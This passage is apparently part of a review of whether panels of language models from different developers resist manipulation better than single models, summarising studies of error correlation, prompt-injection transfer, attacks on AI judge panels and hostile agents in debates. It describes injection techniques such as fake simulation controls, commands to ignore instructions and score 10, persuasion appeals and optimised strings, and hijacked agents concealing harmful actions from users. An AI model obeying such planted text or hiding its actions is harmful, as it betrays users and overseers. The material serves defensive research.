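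*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how little benefit a lower correlation between errors can bring. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 15 models from five families to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

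Their formula for two models that err with probabilities p1 and p2, and whose errors have correlation r, is

P(both wrong) = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

A pair of agents that are harder to fool can be safer than a more diverse pair. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. The same arithmetic applies to two agents reading a manipulated text, with each agent's chance of being fooled in place of its error rate.

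| Study and task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: how two sentences relate | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen: mixed general questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: harder general questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: product facts (one model per family, three prompts) | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: true or false claims, read by probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |

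Pairing models from different families lowers the correlation in every row, by between 0.02 and 0.19. But the benefit can be too small to detect. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, and the correlation was not detectably higher within families than across them. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

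### Choosing models for their differences

Knowing who developed a model gives only a rough idea of how it works, and an operator might do better by measuring differences between models directly. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with file compression in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of replies together and separately. Replies with a similar structure shrink more when compressed together. They then repeated the process with scrambled text to remove similarities that came only from length or the mix of characters.

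Pairs of models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the link was modest. The researchers then used the measure to pick the 200 most diverse of 501,942 possible groups of five, and compared them with equally capable groups. Under majority voting, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. They gave 72.4 correct answers per 100, compared with 71.6.

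The benefit depended on the decision rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were right about as often when they did answer. Their extra disagreement mostly led to abstentions. If a proposal fails whenever too few agents support it, those abstentions count as rejections, which helps a manipulator who wants to block it.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) applied a harder test by checking whether a group's vote beats its best model. Kim formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best model in 9.95% of groups on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. In every group, at least one of the weaker models correctly answered a question that the best model got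 wrong. But the two weaker models outvoted a correct best model about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one.

An operator doesn't always know which model is best. When Kim picked the model that did best on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, votes beat it more often, but still in only about 16%, 13% and 3% of groups.

Kim also audited five common measures of diversity to see whether they predict such gains. One measure, which counts the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so a group could score as "diverse" because its members were weak. How often two members failed together was more informative. Among groups of similar accuracy, those whose members failed together more often tended to gain less on two of the three tests, and the third result was uncertain.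 But once Kim accounted for the accuracy of every member, none of the five measures improved predictions for new questions much.

These findings are compatible with Tieman and Markou's because the two studies compare different things. Among equally capable groups, choosing a more diverse one removes some shared errors. But if the alternative is one clearly better model, that gain is usually too small to make up for the group's weaker members. So an operator should first drop the weak models, then choose for diversity among the rest.

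### Questions that every model fails

A vote can't select the correct answer if no model on the panel gives it. Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On competition mathematics, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The best model solved 83.6%, while choosing the correct answer whenever any model gave it would have solved at most 94.8%. A bell-curve statistical estimate that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of problems. In programming, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 hard problems.

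This limit almost vanished on graduate-level science questions, where at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 multiple-choice questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the same questions and asked the models to write their own answers, all the models failed on 10 (12.7%). The format must explain much of the difference, because with four options some model will nearly always be right by luck. If 52 models guessed independently, they would all miss a question about once in three million.

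A vote to approve or reject a proposal also has few options, so in a large panel some agent will usually be right. That helps only if the decision rule can pick out that agent, and a majority vote can't when the others are wrong. Across all 455 groups of three from a smaller pool of 15 models, the majority scored on average 10 percentage points below the best member on harder general questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

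Chen also found a case where mixing three different models of similar quality beat taking three answers from the single best model, by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

### Why the errors overlap

None of these experiments isolates the cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and check software, lists three likely causes: developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models, and test against the same benchmarks. A misconception widespread on the web can therefore enter many models. Developers could also develop the same habits by keeping changes that raise scores on the same benchmarks.

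Models can also inherit errors through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs and learns some of its mistakes along with its skills. Outsiders may not know that models from different developers are related in this way. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but found that the two chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The match could reflect an undisclosed connection or an error in the leaderboard's data.

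Post-training probably contributes as well. At this later stage, developers teach a model how to respond, often by rewarding replies that people prefer. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others, who found that a model's outputs vary less after this kind of training. Wu and others compared outputs from one model at a time, so their finding is only indirect evidence of what happens across developers.

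Kohli's judges shared what looks like a learned habit of choosing "contradiction" too readily. Wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on questions that all nine got wrong, though it was the correct answer to only 16.5% of all questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. If models have learned similar ways of reasoning, more reasoning may lead them to the same wrong conclusion.

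Tieman and Markou likewise suspect that training data, model designs and distillation have converged. Their 38 models came from 20 providers, yet the replies varied little in meaning. This may be why selecting for diversity removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

### From honest mistakes to attacks

Nobody in these studies tried to deceive the models, so the results are only indirect evidence about manipulation. An ordinary mistake usually comes from missing knowledge or a misreading, while a prompt injection exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions. Two models that misread the same financial tables could react differently to a hidden command, and two that make different mistakes could both follow it.

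Models whose mistakes have a low correlation on ordinary questions can still share a weakness that only an attacker would look for, as in the earlier example of agents that copy a shared source.

Training on the same material, a likely cause of shared errors, may also give models the same weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a mixed panel remains exposed to attacks that transfer between models. But similar training can also protect models. If every developer trains its models to ignore commands in web pages, they will all resist the same crude attacks, and their similar behaviour will do no harm.

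Shared honest mistakes can also help a manipulator directly. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer to 29 of the 1,000 questions. A manipulator could test different wordings of a proposal on public models, looking for one that they all misread in the same way. A filter for hidden commands or false statements would not catch that wording.

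## Does a planted text that fools one model fool the others?

Researchers can test this by trying texts that worked on one model on others. The largest such test grew out of a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran the contest with help from several AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and succeeded 8,648 times.

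Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email, fixing code or working through a booking system. The attacker controlled one text the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to look innocent so that the user wouldn't notice. The website hid the models' names, which stopped participants from targeting a developer whose models they expected to be weak.

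Planted text fooled Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%, with the other models in between. A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science test, but the planted text fooled Kimi K2 in 4.8% of attempts, compared with Gemini's 8.5%. An operator who picks the most capable model from each developer therefore won't necessarily get the ones that are hardest to fool.

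### Rerunning the attacks that worked

After the contest, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679 attacks. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, leaving out scenarios with images for models that can't process images.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had already worked on. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba and one of the easiest targets, worked 0% of the time on Opus and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked 1% to 5% of the time on Opus and more than 10% of the time on every other model.

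Models don't always respond the same way twice, so many attacks that had fooled a model failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. On Claude and GPT models, attacks worked again at least half the time. An attack that had fooled Opus was therefore about as likely to work on a different developer's model as a typical attack was to work again on the same model.

These results only loosely fit the nested weaknesses described earlier, in which any text that fools a strong model also fools the weaker ones. Attacks that had beaten Opus failed on some weaker models more than half the time. Still, rates near the top of the 44% to 81% range are bad for a panel, because adding agents helps the manipulator once the rate exceeds one half.

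Such texts are hard to find. Attacks on Opus succeeded 0.5% of the time, or about once in 200 attempts, and nobody beat it in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. But successes came at a fairly steady pace throughout the contest, so a patient attacker had reason to continue. A manipulator may not need to beat Opus if weaker models hold a majority of the panel's votes.

The sample is also small. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 60% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

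Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks by grouping successful texts with very similar wording. The largest group contained 63 near-identical texts that had beaten nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A single participant wrote all 63, telling the agent in each that it was in a simulation and presenting a fake set of controls for it. With small edits to one idea, this person got past models from several developers, as a manipulator facing a mixed panel would want to do.

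This doesn't prove that any one of the 63 texts would fool all nine models, since the small edits may have mattered. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that universal attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

### Giving every model the same texts

Contest participants could practise on an easy model and then reuse what worked on a harder one. Some texts that beat Opus may therefore have started as texts that beat weaker models, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this reuse may inflate the transfer rates.

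Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* by writing their attacks in advance and testing six models on the same 630 cases. The agents did everyday jobs on copies of websites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each attack combined a form of persuasion that works on people, such as an appeal to authority, with a trick known to work on language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

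Injections worked on GPT-5 in 13% of cases and on DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. Those that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with about 28% if the models had failed independently. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred less often, 39.1% of the time on average, but that was still nearly twice the roughly 21% expected under independence.

The average correlation between two models' failures, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.46. This is higher than the 0.39 that Kohli found for ordinary mistakes in judging sentence pairs. By Kish's formula, the six models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The highest correlation, 0.66, was between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are from different developers. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.46.

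Some of this correlation comes from the test cases rather than the models. For example, planted buttons produced 77.5% of all successful attacks, so every model was more likely to be fooled when the attack used a button. This does little to protect a panel, because a manipulator can choose whichever form of attack works best.

The one-way pattern of transfer is partly arithmetic. In this test, 71 injections fooled both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is 89% of the 80 that fooled GPT-5 but only 26% of the 273 that fooled DeepSeek-R1. The percentages will differ in this way whenever one model is fooled much less often than another. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, which may be true, but the lopsided percentages alone are not strong evidence for it.

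The six models had somewhat different weak points. DeepSeek-R1 was swayed most often by appeals to authority, Gemini 2.5 Flash by offers of a favour in return, and GPT-5 by claims that others had already complied or that complying fitted an earlier commitment. These differences give a mixed panel some protection, although a manipulator might be able to combine several appeals in one text.

Injections also succeeded more often when they mentioned the agent's task. Korgul and colleagues changed up to a fifth of the wording to add this, and successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. The sample was small. Such tailoring is easy in a vote because all the agents have the same task and the manipulator knows what it is.

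### Strings fitted to one model

An attacker with access to a model's internal workings can also use a program that repeatedly changes a string of characters, looking for versions that make the model more likely to obey. The result often looks like gibberish. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, made such strings for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried successful ones on seven other models.

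The strings worked 22% to 36% of the time on three much larger Qwen models. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but strings designed to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Study | Type of attack | Model already beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Written by contestants | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
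| Dziemian and colleagues | Written by contestants | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Written by contestants | Qwen3 VL | 0–1% on Claude Opus and Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |
| Korgul and colleagues | Prewritten persuasion | GPT-5 | 74–90% |
| Korgul and colleagues | Prewritten persuasion | DeepSeek-R1 | 26–54% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Optimised strings | Qwen3-4B | 22–36% on other Qwen models, below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude, 2–8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash |

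The table slightly exaggerates the contrast between the two types of attack. Hofer and colleagues started from a weak model, and in the contest even readable attacks that had beaten a weak Qwen model almost never worked on Claude. It is fairer to compare the attacks on vulnerable targets. The contest's attacks transferred to Qwen3 VL 25% to 64% of the time, while the strings transferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash 2% to 8% of the time, although that model was fooled in 30% of Korgul and colleagues' cases. The gap is large, though its exact size is uncertain because the tasks differed.

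Using different base models therefore protects far better against attacks fitted to one model's internals than against persuasive plain language. A string of gibberish depends on quirks in how one model, or one family, processes text, whereas a readable attack exploits the ability to understand and act on instructions, which every developer trains into its models. Even among readable attacks, though, the contest texts that imitated a model's own reasoning transferred slightly less well than the best types, perhaps because models expect different formats. Hofer and colleagues also note that optimising a string on several models at once could make it transfer better.

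Readable attacks also worked more often on their original target. Hofer and colleagues had a language model write and revise injections without access to the target's internals. Its attacks worked on Qwen3-4B about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the optimised strings. Attacks it developed directly against GPT-5 worked on that model about 5% of the time. Hofer and colleagues didn't test whether the readable attacks transferred between models.

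The two models were misled by different kinds of text. Qwen3-4B often obeyed messages that posed as orders from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, but could be misled by text that resembled the expected document or presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. The text that misled GPT-5 is more worrying for a vote. Proposals are full of legitimate requirements and requests, so a filter for commands would probably miss it.

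### Defences and software

Readable attacks don't always transfer well between models. *CounterSteer* (2026) examines a challenge in which teams attacked two models protected by the same defence, sometimes sending both an identical message. The shared message beat at least one model in 285 cases, but it beat both in only 22. A message that beat one model also beat the other 14.3% of the time.

In another test from the same paper, attacks tuned on other models succeeded 7.0% of the time when the prompt warned the agent not to follow instructions in the material, and 25.4% of the time without such warnings. An operator can therefore lower the transfer rate between two models by adding warnings to the prompt, without replacing either model.

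The software around a model also affects whether an attack works. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 456 attacks that had worked in one agent program and repeated them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of the drop must be chance, since attacks often fail on a second try. In some cases the agents also struggled with their ordinary work in the new program. But the result suggests that panels could benefit from running agents on different software as well as different models.

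The ranking of models can change with the setting. GPT-5 was the hardest of the six models to fool in Korgul and colleagues' test. But in Nguyen and colleagues' test, attacks against it succeeded 26.3% of the time, the fourth-highest rate among 19 models, and it often treated instructions planted in files as a legitimate part of the job. An operator who relies on one especially robust agent to protect a panel from manipulation should therefore test that agent on voting itself.

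### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025, and developers have since worked to make their models more resistant. In *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an AI system that attacks OpenAI's own models, the company wrote that its latest models scored near the maximum on the common tests. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, one of its newer models, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections arrive in outside material, such as a web page or, in a vote, a proposal.

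High scores against familiar attacks can be misleading, however. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a language model to write injections that would beat GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it on six models it had never trained against. It beat all six at least some of the time, whereas a standard, unchanging attack failed every time on five of them.

| Target | Success per text | Cases where at least one of ten texts worked |
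|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (trained against) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |

Yin and colleagues' attacker fooled three of the six models more often than the model it had trained against, including the newer OpenAI model GPT-6-Luna and a Qwen model trained specially to resist injection. This weakens GenLayer's argument that a manipulator will struggle against unknown models. The attacker needed no practice on its new targets, so keeping a panel's membership secret would not have stopped it.

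The attacker's skill at writing injections transferred between models here, but that doesn't mean a single text would fool them all. The attacker wrote ten texts for each case, and the published rates don't measure how often the same text beat several models. This matters because a manipulator usually gets to submit only one proposal to the whole panel. The six targets also didn't include any of Anthropic's models, which were the hardest to beat in the Gray Swan contest.

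Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a new Gray Swan contest for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from a November 2026 challenge with 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This range is about as wide as in the earlier contest, though the new challenge was not limited to injections.

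The security company PromptArmor claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* test succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. These results show that recent models are still vulnerable individually, but not whether the same text fools several of them. The rerun of the 2,679 attacks is therefore still the most detailed evidence on that question.

### From hijacked tasks to votes

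These agents were using tools, writing code or browsing websites, not voting, and the attacker wanted them to do something their user plainly would not want. The contest also gave attackers unusual help by showing them the whole conversation the agent had seen and telling them exactly which action to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the extra filters some of them normally use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

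A manipulator of a vote would usually know less about each agent's instructions than the contest's attackers did, but would share some of their advantages. The manipulator writes the proposal, knows that every agent will read it and knows which vote to aim for. Voting is also part of the agent's normal job, so a monitor for unusual behaviour would not flag it. However, an agent asked to judge a proposal may read it more sceptically than an agent looking up a calendar entry.

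The contest also required the harmful action to be concealed, which made success harder than it would be in some votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply hid this only about half the time, so its success rate was 8.5%. Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and concealed it in roughly a quarter of those cases. If nobody reads the agents' explanations before counting their votes, the 16% and 2% figures are the relevant ones.

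The manipulator also has to fool enough agents to swing the vote, using the same text on all of them. Measuring how often that happens requires testing attacks on whole panels, because it can't be worked out from transfer rates between pairs of models.

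## How have mixed panels performed when they were attacked?

Few researchers have attacked a whole panel and counted how often its decision changed. Some tested silent votes, in which each agent votes without seeing the others' answers. Others let the agents discuss the question first, which gives a manipulator a second way to influence them.

### Silent votes

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested silent panels of AI judges, models that score a text or choose the better of two. They first attacked five judges one at a time: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's small Llama 3.2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The judges assessed chatbot replies, search answers and code in four tasks of 50 items each.

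The researchers used four attacks. The basic injection was a command for the judge to ignore its instructions and give a score of 10. The second attack put a string of very rare words in front of a similar command, and the third hid the command behind relevant-sounding text and a fake system notice. In the fourth, adaptive attack, a program tested texts on the target judge and kept improving the best ones, for up to 20 rounds of 50 texts. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed which answer the judge preferred.

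The rare-word trick came from the winning entry in a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Contestants wrote short essays meant to make AI judges disagree as much as possible. Successful essays swayed some judges but not others, so at least some weaknesses differ between models.

The full results in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cover panels of three, five and seven judges. The table compares them with single judges.

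| Who decides | Basic injection | Rare words | Misdirection | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Average of the five single judges | 49.3% | 41.1% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Three judges, same architecture | 38.5% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 29.3% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Five judges, mixed | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
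| Seven judges, mixed | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

At face value, this is the best evidence yet for GenLayer's claim. Mixed panels of three did 7 to 9 percentage points better than panels of three whose members shared an architecture, and every increase in size made the mixed panels safer.

Mixed panels may have done better partly because they contained better models. Maloyan and Namiot don't say which models were on which panel. If the mixed panels of three included GPT-4 or Claude and the others consisted of small open models, the mixed panels would have done better even if diversity gave no protection. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) describes the experiments on single-family panels as preliminary and says that measuring the effect needs a separate study.

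The make-up of the seven-judge panel is also uncertain, since Maloyan and Namiot name only five models in their main experiment. An appendix lists settings for two more, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which probably filled the remaining seats. The paper gives no attack rates for either.

### Why the panel results look too good

The panel results are hard to reconcile with the results for single judges. The basic injection fooled the five judges 49% of the time on average. If seven independent judges were each fooled at that rate, the binomial formula predicts that a majority would be fooled about 48% of the time, but the published figure is 12.4%.

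The decision rule can explain part of this gap. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60% of a panel to agree, so a panel of seven needed five matching votes instead of the four that make a simple majority. That lowers the expected capture rate from 48% to 22%. But the rule makes no difference to a panel of five, where a simple majority of three is already 60%. If the five judges were independent, the basic injection should capture the panel about 49% of the time, but the published figure is 18.7%.

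The two extra judges, Mistral and Phi, could explain the rest of the gap for the panel of seven if each resisted the basic injection about as well as Claude 3 Opus did. That is unlikely for small open models, since the injection succeeded 58% to 67% of the time against the three in the main experiment. It also wouldn't explain the result for the panel of five.

Under the adaptive attack, only GPT-4 and Claude were right more than half the time, so Condorcet's theorem alone doesn't explain the benefit of a mixed panel. In his thesis, Maloyan suggests that models with different architectures make less correlated errors, so a majority can still reach the right verdict when some members fail.

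Lower correlation between judges doesn't fully explain the published figures, because even independent judges should do much worse. To outperform independent judges, they would have to fail on different attacks more often than chance would produce. The transfer results show no such pattern among the open models. A basic injection that had worked on one of them worked on another 62.6% of the time, about the same as the average success rate against these models, 61.4%.

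The adaptive attack gives a stranger result, which doesn't depend on any assumption about independence. The attack fooled the five judges 58.6% of the time on average, or 2.93 judges per attempt, yet it captured the panel in only 26.8% of attempts. Because the panel holds only if at most two judges are fooled, that capture rate allows an average of at most 2.80 judges fooled per attempt. Even that average would require every successful attempt to fool all five judges and every failed one to fool exactly two. Sampling error could account for the small gap between 2.80 and 2.93, but no real attack would produce only those two outcomes.

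A more natural explanation is that the panels faced weaker texts. When the program attacked a single judge, it tuned the text to that judge. Every member of a panel gets the same text, and one tuned to Gemma will usually work less well on Claude. The same limit applies to a real proposal, so the panel figure may be realistic, but comparing it with the single-judge figures would then be misleading. Weaker tuning can't explain the result for the basic injection, which was not tuned to any judge.

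Different ways of counting could explain that discrepancy. Maloyan and Namiot also report that the basic injection changed a judge's verdict only 30% of the time on average. In their main results, an attack that moves one judge's score for an essay from 5 to 7 counts as a success, but the panel's median score may barely change. They also found that basic injections succeeded 42% of the time when placed in the judged text and 59% when the attacker could tamper with the judge's instructions. A person who only writes proposals can normally inject only through the text.

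The table shows what each assumption would predict for the basic injection if the judges failed independently.

| Attacks counted against a single judge | Average rate | Agreement needed | Capture of five judges | Capture of seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All successes | 49% | Simple majority | 49% | 48% |
| All successes | 49% | At least 60% | 49% | 22% |
| Successes through the judged text only | 42% | At least 60% | 36% | 12% |
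| Changed verdicts only | 30% | Simple majority | 16% | 12% |
| Changed verdicts only | 30% | At least 60% | 16% | 3% |
| Published result | | At least 60% | 18.7% | 12.4% |

Counting only changed verdicts and using a simple majority comes closest for both panels. However, it ignores the 60% rule and assumes that Maloyan and Namiot counted successes differently for panels and single judges. The 30% figure is also ambiguous, because they may have calculated it from successful attacks only. In that case, the basic injection changed 16% of verdicts overall and would sway a panel of seven independent judges less than 2% of the time.

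How researchers count successes can greatly change the results. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) counted an attack as successful only if the judge switched to the answer the attacker wanted, and by that measure simple planted commands worked about 5% of the time. The models and tasks also differed from Maloyan and Namiot's, so the counting rule explains only some of the difference.

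Even the best-fitting combination assumes independence, which the transfer experiments give little reason to expect. The thesis also widens the margin of error on the adaptive attack against seven judges from ±2.5 to ±5.5 percentage points. It's reasonable to conclude that a large mixed panel resisted these attacks better than a weak judge did, but the published rates are a poor basis for predicting how another panel would do.

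A panel can also resist an attack without reaching a good decision. Maloyan describes a procedure in which a person reviews any case where too few judges agree. If the researchers counted such cases as failed attacks, some of the panel's apparent protection came from handing the decision to the reviewer. Where the lack of a decision counts as a rejection, a manipulator could try to get a rejection by splitting the judges, and the Kaggle contestants showed that people can cause such splits on purpose.

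### Is the panel better than its best member?

In Maloyan's thesis, mixed panels of five to seven judges cut the success rate of the adaptive attack by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with Gemma 3 4B, the judge that was easiest to fool. An operator who could run GPT-4 and Claude would be unlikely to use Gemma as the only judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the reduction was 16 to 24 points.

The mixed panel of three was barely better than Claude alone. It did half a point better against the first two attacks and about three and a half points better against the other two, all within the margin of error. The panel of seven cut Claude's rates by more than half. If that result is correct, adding weaker models to a strong one made the decision much safer, but the result comes from the same panel figures that are hard to reproduce.

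The judges in this experiment were also fairly close in quality. Adding up the votes works much less well when one model is far more robust than the rest. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found such a gap among newer models when it planted injections in the material from which five models wrote compliance documents. The attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 5 10.7% of the time, but on GPT-4o 55.8%, Mistral-7B 83.8%, Llama 3.1 8B 85.5% and Qwen2.5 7B 89.7% of the time.

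If these five models voted by majority and failed independently, the attacks would capture the panel about 83% of the time. The rate would be at least 42% however their failures overlapped, because the attacks fool more than three of the five models on average. The attacks would succeed against Claude Sonnet 5 alone at most a quarter as often as against the panel.

Relying on the strongest model also has a weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted four types of attack at least 95% of the time, including commands to override its instructions. Most of its failures came from a fifth type, falsification, which worked about 45% of the time if the average weights all five types equally. Falsification worked on GPT-4o every time. A second robust model would therefore help most if it resisted falsification.

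### Panels that discuss first

In a discussion, each agent reads what the others wrote and may change its answer. A hostile agent can use this to persuade the others to make a mistake, though honest agents can also point mistakes out.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three agents on mathematics and science problems. The agents answered alone in the first of five rounds. In each later round, they read the others' latest replies and answered again. The manipulator controlled one agent and told it to argue confidently for a particular wrong answer. This models someone who has taken over one member of a panel, for example by running the agent or hijacking its instructions. The honest agents read no planted text except that member's replies.

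The researchers measured how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that every honest agent had answered correctly at the start. They replaced one of the honest agents with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Original model and test | No hostile agent | One hostile copy | One hostile copy, one honest agent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
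| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

On the Llama panel, replacing one honest copy with gpt-oss-120b cut the losses from 30.8% to 6.1%, even with the manipulator still present. Three honest copies of Llama lost more than that, 13.6%, when talking only among themselves, so agents built on one model can damage their own correct answers without a manipulator.

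The experiment doesn't show that mixing models alone caused the improvement. The replacement is newer and much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B, so it may have helped because it was right more often and harder to mislead. It also counted as one of the two honest agents in the new panel, so its own resistance to manipulation directly lowered the loss rate. A cleaner test would compare the replacement with an equally strong model from the Llama family.

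The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the model's strength matters. GPT-4.1 started with much lower losses than Llama, and on hard mathematics the hostile copy hardly changed them. The replacement still reduced losses in both tests, but by less than 5 percentage points.

### When the newcomer is hostile

An operator who adds a model from another developer can't always be sure who controls it. Nilayam and colleagues therefore compared an honest newcomer with a hostile one. They started from three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B and replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, which either answered honestly or argued for a wrong answer. They then checked how the two remaining Llama agents changed their answers at the first chance to revise, and counted a change as harmful if the new answer was wrong.

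In the original panel of three copies, 89% of the changes were harmful, compared with 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one. On this measure, the hostile newcomer seems to have done almost no harm.

The agents changed their minds far more often when a different model joined. They changed 12% of their answers in the original panel, 42% when the newcomer was honest and 44% when it was hostile. Harmful changes affected 11% of all answers in the original panel, 15% with the honest newcomer and 40% with the hostile one. By the end of the discussion, the Llama agents were right 42% of the time in the original panel, 71% with the honest newcomer and 22% with the hostile one.

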